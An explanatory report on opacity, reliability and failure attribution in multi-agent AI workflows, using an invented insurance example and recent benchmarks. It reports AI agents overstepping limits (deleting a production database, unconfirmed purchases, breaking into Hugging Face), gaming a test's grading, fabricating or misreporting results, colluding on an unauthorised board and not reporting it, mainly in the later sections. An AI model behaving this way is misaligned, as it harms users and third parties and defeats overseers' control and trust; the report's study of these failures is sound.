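# Uninterpretable AI models in agentic workflows: reliability, trust and accountability

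## What makes an AI agent uninterpretable, and why does it matter more once it acts?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Most agents today run on large language models, which are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process, not from rules written by programmers. Engineers can look up every number, but they mostly cannot explain why the numbers together produce one action rather than another. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

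People complained about opaque AI long before there were agents, but the complaint has become more pressing because organisations now hand these models long pieces of work. According to OpenAI figures in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), the share of active users at organisations outside OpenAI who used Codex, the company's coding agent, rose from almost none in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026. In a sample of individual Codex users, about a quarter had delegated at least one job that a model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

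### An insurer with three agents

An agentic workflow is a process in which one or more agents, other software and people pass work to each other over many steps. An insurer might handle home claims this way. One agent reads each claim, with its photographs and emails, and writes a short record. A second agent checks the record against the customer's policy. A third pays or refuses the claim. An employee approves the results in batches of forty, from a screen that shows one line per claim.

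Now suppose a customer's pipe bursts overnight, but the reading agent records it as a slow leak, which the policy excludes. The policy agent reports that the customer has no cover, which is correct given the record it received. The payment agent refuses the claim. The employee sees a line that looks like every correct refusal in the batch, and approves it.

This insurer is invented, but some real ones work in a similar way. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars over food that spoiled in a power cut. Nemo has seven agents. A planner starts the workflow, others handle data security, coverage, weather, fraud and the payout amount, and an audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for the person who decides on payment. Allianz is more careful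 than the invented insurer in one important way, because it sends possible refusals in the Australian scheme to experienced claims handlers, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. In its German pet insurance, however, 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025.

Researchers call arrangements like these sociotechnical, meaning that people and rules shape the behaviour along with the software. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which algorithms, data, organisational practices, regulation and social norms together produce the behaviour. The term is useful for explaining the wrong refusal. The model misread a claim, but the batch size of forty, the one-line display and whoever decided that this was enough checking also contributed.

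### Interpretability, explanation, justification

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts a definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A model can therefore be more interpretable to one observer than to another. People also use the word for research on making models more interpretable.

One way to understand a model's decision is through an explanation, which is an account of the decision that a person or system gives to someone. Another is to build a model simple enough to read directly, but large language models are far too complex for that. Explanations of agents therefore tend to be post hoc. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses this common term for methods that try to work out what drove a finished model's output without changing the model. The resulting explanation may not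 match what the model computed.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reserves the term "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. If the payment agent refuses a claim and cites the right clause, it has produced a justification. The clause may still have played no part in the refusal, and nobody can tell whether it did by reading it.

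### What full access would cure

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (the gap between people who write code and people who don't), and the workings of machine learning algorithms at scale. She separated them because they need different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) summarises these distinctions and extends them to AI governance.

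If an outside examiner had everything the insurer and its suppliers have, including the models' numbers, the training data, the source code and the logs, secrecy would no longer be an obstacle. The customer, and probably the employee with the batch of forty, would still lack expertise, but the insurer could solve that by training or hiring people. The opacity of machine learning would remain. Even a first-rate engineer with full access could not tell from the models' numbers why a burst pipe became a slow leak. A model is "uninterpretable" in the strict sense when nobody, even with full access, can trace its outputs to reasons that a competent person could understand and check.

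*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which takes its examples from the military, similarly distinguishes systems that are opaque in principle from those that are opaque only in practice, to users who lack the capacity to interrogate them. It also notes that technical illiteracy is only one of the practical limits. An expert with thirty seconds per claim can do little more than a layperson. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses different labels but also separates opacity caused by power structures from opacity caused by the method of processing. The distinction matters in a dispute because a court can order a company to hand over a model, but that order won't make an inherently opaque model understandable.

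There is now a debate about how permanent the machine-learning kind of opacity is. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neural networks are less messy than they look. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons, the small units that make up a network, in an early language model, GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that a preliminary audit of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, put the share near 90%, although that audit counted "neuron poles" (roughly, the two directions in which a neuron can respond).

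Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with an innocent meaning could do something else in combination with others. This second objection seems more important for agents, because explaining the refused claim requires knowing how the neurons worked together as well as what each one means.

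### What can be opaque in a workflow

The model's internal computation is only one of the things people may fail to see. Agents also produce written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, as they work towards an answer or action. This text is another output of the same model and can leave things out, even though its plain language makes it look like a direct view of the computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in autumn 2026 that agents might now be able to hide their visible reasoning, as the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV reported in *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) ask engineers to separate explanations that offer testable evidence about why the agent acted from narratives that merely rationalise an outcome.

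An agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and results on one task, can also be hard to follow, usually because nobody kept the record or someone else has it. When several agents share a job, their trajectories have to be combined before anyone can follow the work. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a meeting of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026 about the risks of agents, describes workflows that combine one firm's model with another's orchestration software and a third party's tools. A supervisor may see only the final output although the relevant event happened several steps earlier, and another company may control the logs.

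The company that built the model knows the most about it but often cannot see the workflow in which it runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to group customers' separate requests into sessions of agent activity. Since the firm that runs the workflow has no view into the model, neither company can see both.

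Finally, the organisation can be opaque. Someone chose the model, set the batch size, decided which refusals need a second look, and had (or lacked) the authority to switch the agent off. The documents recording those decisions may be out of date. Jenkins and colleagues note that software engineers already struggle to keep documentation current for ordinary systems.

Understanding one of these does not explain the others. An investigator with a complete account of the reading agent's computation would know why "burst" became "slow leak", but not that the policy agent never opened the photographs. If she had the full trajectory instead, she could find the message where the claim went wrong, but could not tell whether the next burst-pipe claim would go wrong in the same way. She could not learn from either who decided that forty at a time was reasonable. Zhu and colleagues make a related criticism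 of current interpretability methods, most of which were developed for static models that make single predictions.

### What changes once the model acts

When a model gives one answer to one question, the person who asked can often check the answer without knowing the model's reasons, but this is harder with an agent. Al-Refai and colleagues describe an agent's work as a loop in which it observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Each round depends on the ones before it, so a mistake in one round becomes an input to later ones. A wrong note saved in memory during one task can also affect later tasks.

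An agent's actions also have effects outside the conversation. A user can't disregard a deleted file or a sent payment the way a reader can disregard a bad paragraph. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In Anthropic's analysis of tool calls by its customers' agents, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, but at that rate a million calls would include 8,000 irreversible actions.

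People also pay less attention to each step. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. On Anthropic's general platform, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise less of the work on complex tasks, which are the hardest to follow.

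Agents still mostly work in short stretches with human oversight. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds, and only the longest 0.1% grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A study by Pan and colleagues, covered in The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight*, found that about 68% of the agents companies had in production took fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt more often than beginners, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each action to watching for trouble.

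That reading is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works. But a person who supervises by interrupting the agent has to notice that something is wrong. If the agent is opaque, they can notice only from what it did or wrote, and in the burst pipe case neither showed a problem.

### Reliability, trust and accountability

Four words need separating before the damage can be described.

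Rabanser and colleagues judge an agent's reliability by whether it behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with small changes in its surroundings, signals when it is likely to fail, and does little harm when it fails. They treat reliability as distinct from capability. An agent that always fails on handwritten insurance claims and one that fails on random claims can have the same average score, but an insurer can plan for the first agent's failures because they are predictable. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

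Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Al-Refai and colleagues include in trustworthiness whether engineers can verify and audit what the system does. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. Researchers call the match between the two trust calibration, and measure it by checking whether people follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

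Accountability is the duty of people and organisations to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Moral blame is a separate question, and philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody seems to be to blame. A highly reliable workflow could still fail on accountability if it wrongly refused one claim in ten thousand and no one could tell the customer why.

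The worry about opaque agents is that one problem leads to the next. Because nobody can check the model's reasons, some failures look like successes. The employee who has approved months of apparently clean batches then relies on the agents more than they deserve. When the customer with the burst pipe complains, the insurer cannot show which step went wrong or why, so nobody has to answer for it. That last step rests on a premise from Jenkins and colleagues that accountability depends on traceability, the ability to reconstruct the circumstances in which a system acted.

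Each step in this argument can be challenged. Allianz compares its systems' outputs with actual claim outcomes on management dashboards, which might expose wrong refusals without anyone inspecting a model's internals. People may distrust opaque systems from the start and rely on them too little. The law can hold a company liable for a harm whatever its cause, as no-fault product liability does. An employee with forty lines on a screen might have missed the burst pipe even if every model in the chain had been fully interpretable.

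## How does a small error become a failure of the whole workflow?

Suppose a task takes n steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right will therefore complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

Checking each step makes failure much less likely. If the check catches and repairs 80% of errors, the chance that a step leaves an error behind falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the 100-step task succeeds about 82% of the time. An insurer would probably want a success rate closer to 99%. To reach that with the same check, the agents could make no more than about one error in 2,000 steps.

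Taken literally, this arithmetic makes long tasks look hopeless for any agent with a noticeable error rate. But agents now complete many of them.

### Why agents beat the arithmetic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can handle. It times skilled people and runs agents on the same tasks, then fits a curve that relates the agents' success to the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimates rose from 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These estimates can be very noisy, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant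 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

If a 12-hour task takes an agent 500 steps, then under the formula pⁿ it must get 99.86% of steps right to have an even chance of success. A more plausible explanation is that many errors aren't fatal. A programming agent that makes a typo runs the code, sees the error message and fixes it, whereas under pⁿ the typo would end the task.

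OpenAI's internal figures are also evidence against simple compounding. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents succeeded in October 2026 on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, and 46% would drop to 21%.

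Besides self-correction, the slower decline may also come from a mixture of tasks, some easy for an agent at any length and others impossible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides evidence for this. METR runs each task six times. On tasks near the limit of GPT-5's ability, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result all six times. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks the agent can't do, and running it again won't help with those.

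It is doubtful how much of this applies to an insurer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own caveats that software scores its original tasks automatically, that the tasks involve no other agents, and that very few of them punish mistakes. An agent in that setting can often just try again. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% threshold doesn't measure reliable performance. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not the 99% horizon an insurer would most want, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Results on ordinary office work are also less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

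### When the arithmetic is too kind

The 82% figure assumed that the check misses errors at random. If the checking agent runs on the same model as the agent it checks, a photograph that misleads one may well mislead the other. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes compensating for unreliable agents by having several do the same step and reach a consensus. If three agents each misread 5% of claims independently, a majority vote is wrong on only 0.7%, but if all three misread the same claims, the vote is unanimously wrong on 5%.

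Discussion between agents can remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents critiqued each other's views and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

The formula also doesn't account for actions that an agent can't undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would not restore the account's original name.

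Resetting an agent can make things worse because, under current methods for saving and restoring agents, a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. Conventional software avoids this by attaching a key to each request, so that the receiving system can recognise a duplicate. But an agent writes its request afresh, and Wang and colleagues point out that the new version may no longer match the old key.

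### How an error travels

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, is a common starting point for studying these failures. The paper's data covers more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent*. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: flaws in the system's design or instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these made up about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures, though the figures come from an earlier version with just over 200 runs. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not be enough, because a badly organised group can fail even when its members are capable.

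Their labels describe how a run went wrong, but they don't show how the error developed from its source. Wang and colleagues tried to trace this in 95 failed runs. The most common pattern, found in 74 runs, was that an agent kept a wrong belief and used it again. In 36 runs, an agent drifted gradually away from its goal, and 23 had a cascade, in which one error led to several later ones. A run could show more than one pattern.

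Errors can also spread through messages between agents. In ten runs, all from one system, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents that answered never saw the real question. A message can also sound more certain than its evidence allows. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the later agents in a sequence committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

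The burst pipe case shows how a stored error can grow. Suppose the insurer's reading agent saves its records and consults them when new documents arrive. After the refusal, the customer sends in a plumber's invoice for a burst pipe. The agent opens the file, finds "slow leak", and records the invoice as a repair to a known leak. The policy agent now has two consistent records, and it upholds the refusal. Two months later, a weakened ceiling collapses in the same room. The reading agent finds a history of leaking at the address and attributes the damage to poor maintenance, which the policy also excludes.

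One misreading has now led to three wrong decisions about the customer. Each new record makes the file look better supported, although they all depend on the same mistake.

### Where errors enter, and what might catch them

Wang and colleagues studied 95 runs from six multi-agent systems that answered questions or wrote programs in sandboxes (closed test environments). An instance of Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error began, how it spread and whether anything contradicted it. In the larger of the two collections of runs, errors typically began early, at a median of 18% of the way through. Across both collections, 42% of errors began with a wrong decision despite adequate information, 26% with a fabrication (such as reporting a lookup the agent never performed) and 11% with an observation the agent misread or dropped.

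Misreadings like the burst pipe travelled furthest. They took a median of 8.5 steps to reach the final failure, compared with five for fabrications.

Agents usually had enough information to notice the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, as the plumber's invoice did. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

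An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan but kept the belief that had spoiled the old one. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error.

The table gives the share of runs in which each control, as judged in the study, would have detected the error and been able to act on it. The insurance examples are illustrations.

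| Control | How an insurer might use it | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | A separate agent compares each record with the photographs and emails | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed at the start | No refusal without a cause of damage that the evidence supports | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | Someone asks the plumber what happened | 43% |
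| Rules for stopping a stalled task | A disputed claim goes to a person after two attempts | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | "Slow leak" must link to the email or photograph behind it | 38% |
| Human review | A claims handler reads the file before a refusal | 33% |

These percentages are judgements from reading the records. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, and no human annotators checked the results. The figure for independent judges calls for particular caution because in 44 runs a verifier had already approved something wrong. The original errors in those runs ranged from bad decisions and fabrications to corrupted handoffs. Adding a judge helps only if it checks the right evidence and acts on what it finds.

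The sample also consists entirely of failures, so it can't show how often agents notice and fix their mistakes. METR's results suggest that they do so fairly often, at least in programming. None of the 95 runs caused the kind of outside harm that a wrongly refused claim would.

### Right on average, or right every time

So far p has stood for the chance of getting a step right, but one number may not be enough. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether models that can do a simple task do it every time. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

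On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. All five could solve every family at least once in four attempts, so they had the ability but didn't use it consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

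Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in a trial, so ordinary questions should produce fewer failures. They also left out tools and long tasks to test the model alone. The result still matters for an insurer because visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and the reading agent has to look at photographs. Whether a claim goes through may also depend on the angle from which the customer took the picture. An average score doesn't show this variation, and a supervisor who sees one example succeed may overestimate the agent's reliability.

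### How much of this is due to opacity?

Much of this problem would remain even if engineers fully understood the model. A payment would be just as hard to reverse. A managing agent could still pass on the wrong task, and the policy agent could still lack access to the photographs. In the 68 runs with contradicting evidence, that evidence was already in the record, and finding it required no knowledge of the model's internals. Zhu and colleagues list opaque reasoning and fragile planning as separate risks of agentic systems, and they include under fragile planning small early errors that spread through the tasks depending on them.

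Some failures barely involve the model. Wang and colleagues drew on two collections of runs, the larger of which contains 184, including 58 from a system called Magentic-One. In 25 of those 58, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had produced. An ordinary error report might have helped in these cases, but interpretability research wouldn't have.

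Opacity is a bigger problem when someone tries to predict errors. METR had to run tasks to find out which ones GPT-5 always completed and which it never did. An insurer likewise has to run its claims through a model to find out which ones the model handles correctly. The insurer also can't tell from two models' numbers whether they will misread the same photographs, so it is hard to know how much protection a second agent adds until both have failed together.

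Not knowing why a model made an error also makes the error harder to fix. In the 95 runs, the largest group of errors was wrong decisions the agent made despite having adequate information. An engineer who doesn't know why "burst" became "slow leak" might add an instruction to watch for burst pipes and find that the next fifty claims are handled correctly. She still wouldn't know whether she had removed the cause or only fixed the case she had noticed.

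## After a failure, can anyone find where it began?

When the customer with the burst pipe complains, the insurer has to work out which step of the claim went wrong. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding which agent and which step caused a workflow to fail. Engineers need the answer before they can repair anything, and so does anyone who wants to hold a person or supplier to account.

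Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later research uses. They look for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In symbols, let τ be the trajectory of a task, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the task failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, leave everything before it alone, and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new trajectory τ′(i, t). The mistake is decisive if

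Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(i, t)) = 0.

If several mistakes pass this test, the one with the smallest t counts as the cause.

The burst pipe claim has four steps, from the reading agent's record to the employee's approval. If the reading agent had written "burst pipe", the policy agent would have found that the policy covered the claim and the customer would have been paid, so the first step is decisive. If the employee counts as an agent, the fourth step is decisive too, because sending the claim back would also have prevented the failure. The policy and payment agents acted correctly on what they received. The first step is the earliest decisive one, so the reading agent caused the failure.

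That seems right, but the test requires somebody to judge how the claim would have gone after the correction.

### Two errors, or a bad instruction

Suppose the policy agent had also looked up the wrong policy, one that had lapsed. Either error would then be enough for a refusal. If an engineer corrected only the record, the claim would still fail because of the lapsed policy, and if she corrected only the lookup, it would still fail because of the recorded slow leak. Neither error is therefore decisive under the test, even though both are obvious.

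Zhang and colleagues' wording offers a possible solution, because it says the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". On that interpretation, correcting the record also corrects the lookup, and the reading agent gets all the blame. But a harmless typo at the very start would then also be decisive, since correcting it would correct everything after it.

The definition has a different problem when the fault lies in the instructions. Suppose a manager at the insurer told the reading agent to record water damage as a slow leak unless a photograph showed the break, and the agent obeyed. Under this definition, only an agent's action can be a decisive error, so an investigator must either find no error or blame an agent that did what it was told. More than half of the failures that Wang and colleagues traced came from the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule.

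Other researchers have tried to address this. *CoLFA* (2026) describes a rule in the LongRCA benchmark that when one agent gives another an instruction that already contains the error, the instruction is the faulty step. That works for a managing agent, but an instruction the manager wrote in March isn't a step in the trajectory. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) allows a mixed label for cases where both an agent's behaviour and human or system conditions contribute. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators mark every step that contributed to the failure rather than a single step.

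In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look instead for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching errors, failure isn't inevitable until that agent misses one, so the checking agent can be at fault for another agent's mistake.

The employee at the insurer has that job, so this definition moves the cause of the wrong refusal from the reading agent to the employee's approval. But the employee saw only one line per claim. If nobody could have caught the error from that screen, the failure was already inevitable when the reading agent wrote "slow leak". The cause therefore depends on whether the employee had a real chance to catch the error, which can't be determined from the log. An insurer that would rather blame its employee than its software has a reason to say the employee did.

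### How often anyone gets it right

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to measure how well AI models can find decisive errors. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled every system except Magentic-One, which was built by hand. The failures include the Magentic-One runs that Wang and colleagues used.

Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the annotations, or about 27 minutes per failure. If an agent had browsed the web, they had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. They discussed those until everyone agreed, so some of the benchmark's answers were negotiated.

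The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once and named the agent and the step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error, until one step remained.

Reading the whole log at once was the best method for finding the agent responsible for the failure, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for finding the step where the failure began, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for picking a step at random. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

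These results look better if an approximate answer is enough for the insurer. On the Magentic-One logs, the first method came within five steps of the error 43% of the time. All three methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. The insurer could use that to decide which agent to improve first, though it wouldn't help explain why one customer was refused.

Newer methods are much better at finding where a failure began. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) start at the step where the failure became visible and work backwards through the information each step used. They then work forwards, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. They search separately for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and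 a model judges which one, if corrected, would have let the task succeed.

In October 2026, this method found the right agent in 74% of the hand-built system's failures and the right step in 33%. For the generated systems, the figures were 67% and 50%. Under the same conditions, without the correct answer to the original task, the step-by-step method from 2025 had found the right step in 9% of failures on the hand-built system and 15% on the generated systems.

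Some of that gain may come from learning the annotators' conventions, because the method includes rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that carried it out. The logs are also old. The agents in the generated systems ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and their logs have at most ten steps. The scores don't measure how well the method would do on a day's work by a current agent, which probably makes fewer and subtler mistakes.

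In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a dedicated model for this task and got higher scores on a different dataset, TracerTraj. The table lists the main results, but it isn't a ranking because the rows cover different failures and use partly different definitions.

| Study | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, average of both kinds of system | 53.5% | 14.2% |
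| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

Scores of this kind also have limits. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can earn points from where the labels tend to fall in a log. If most errors come early, for example, guessing an early step will often be right. It also cites studies arguing that a single labelled step is often the wrong target. The labels in *ReCast* (2026) give that view some support. Three AI models from different companies independently looked for the root cause of each of 1,496 failures, and all three agreed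 on only 766. For 384, there was no majority and people had to decide.

### What a fuller record adds

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. For instance, if the policy agent reports no cover, its output alone doesn't show whether it received "slow leak" or received "burst pipe" and ignored it.

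The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from three systems. Each comes with the agents' instructions, the exact text each agent saw, the results from its tools, and a copy of the system that researchers can run again. Its developers tested the same attribution method with the agents' outputs alone and with the full record. With outputs alone, the method identified the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the full record, those rates rose to 66% and 30%. This is good news for anyone who runs a workflow, because better record-keeping nearly doubled the success rate for steps without any progress in understanding models.

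Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised the share of failures in which the method found the correct step only a little further, to 33%, even with a full record and a working copy of the system. People also found the task hard. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the failures independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

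Early errors were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's failures, the method located 52% of errors in the last third of the run but only 8% in the first third. A bad plan may do no visible damage until many steps later, when the log is full of more obvious problems. Missing early errors matters because the errors that Wang and colleagues traced typically began in the first fifth of a run.

### Why sharing out the credit doesn't help

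Researchers already have well-tested methods for explaining a single prediction. Many are feature attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. If a model refuses someone a loan, such a method might attribute most of the decision to income and a little to age. It would be convenient to divide the blame for a workflow's failure in the same way, with the agents as the inputs.

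A common way to divide credit is the Shapley value, from game theory. Each participant's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every possible order in which the participants could join one at a time.

Suppose a valid claim gets paid only if all three of the insurer's agents are present. The agents can join in six orders. In each order, the last to join adds all the value and the first two add none. Each agent joins last in two of the six orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 2/6, or one third.

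If one of the three agents makes a mistake, the values are still one third each, whether the reading agent misread the photograph or the payment agent typed the wrong amount. The values measure how much the workflow depends on each agent, and it depends on all three equally, so they don't help an engineer find which one failed.

An investigator could fix the method by adding corrections one at a time instead of agents. In the original burst pipe case, correcting the reading agent is enough for the claim to succeed, so that agent gets the whole value of 1. When the policy agent has also looked up a lapsed policy, the claim succeeds only after both agents are corrected, so each gets one half. This is a more sensible answer than "no decisive error", but the investigator has to know what each agent should have done and how the claim would have gone afterwards, which was already the difficult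 part.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Most benchmark failures are wrong answers to questions, but in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why. Two of them work at METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the board containing over 70,000 messages and files.

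The records suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their answers would be graded, rather than to steal the answers to the test. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. In fact OpenAI's scoring never used the transcripts, so the agents could have just handed in their answers.

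An investigator could hardly have worked this out from the agents' actions alone. The evidence came from their written reasoning, which may not truthfully describe what drove them, although here it largely matched the messages they sent each other. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scoring and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scoring to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

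The transcripts also showed that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. A search found three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to a person or anyone else outside, but none did.

According to the records, one agent set up the main message board and apparently also prompted the search for a way into Hugging Face. That agent comes closest to being the source of the failure, but correcting its actions might not have prevented anything, because other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Fixing the impossible tasks would have removed much of the reason to cheat, and separating the agents properly would have prevented the message board. Both faults are in how people set up the test, so no agent-step pair corresponds to them.

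OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised boards during training in May. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated each other's requests as instructions. Wijk and colleagues couldn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training because that was outside the agreed scope.

### What the investigators could not check

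About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't query. They could read what it had written, but they couldn't rerun it in the same situation with one detail changed. OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to the model either.
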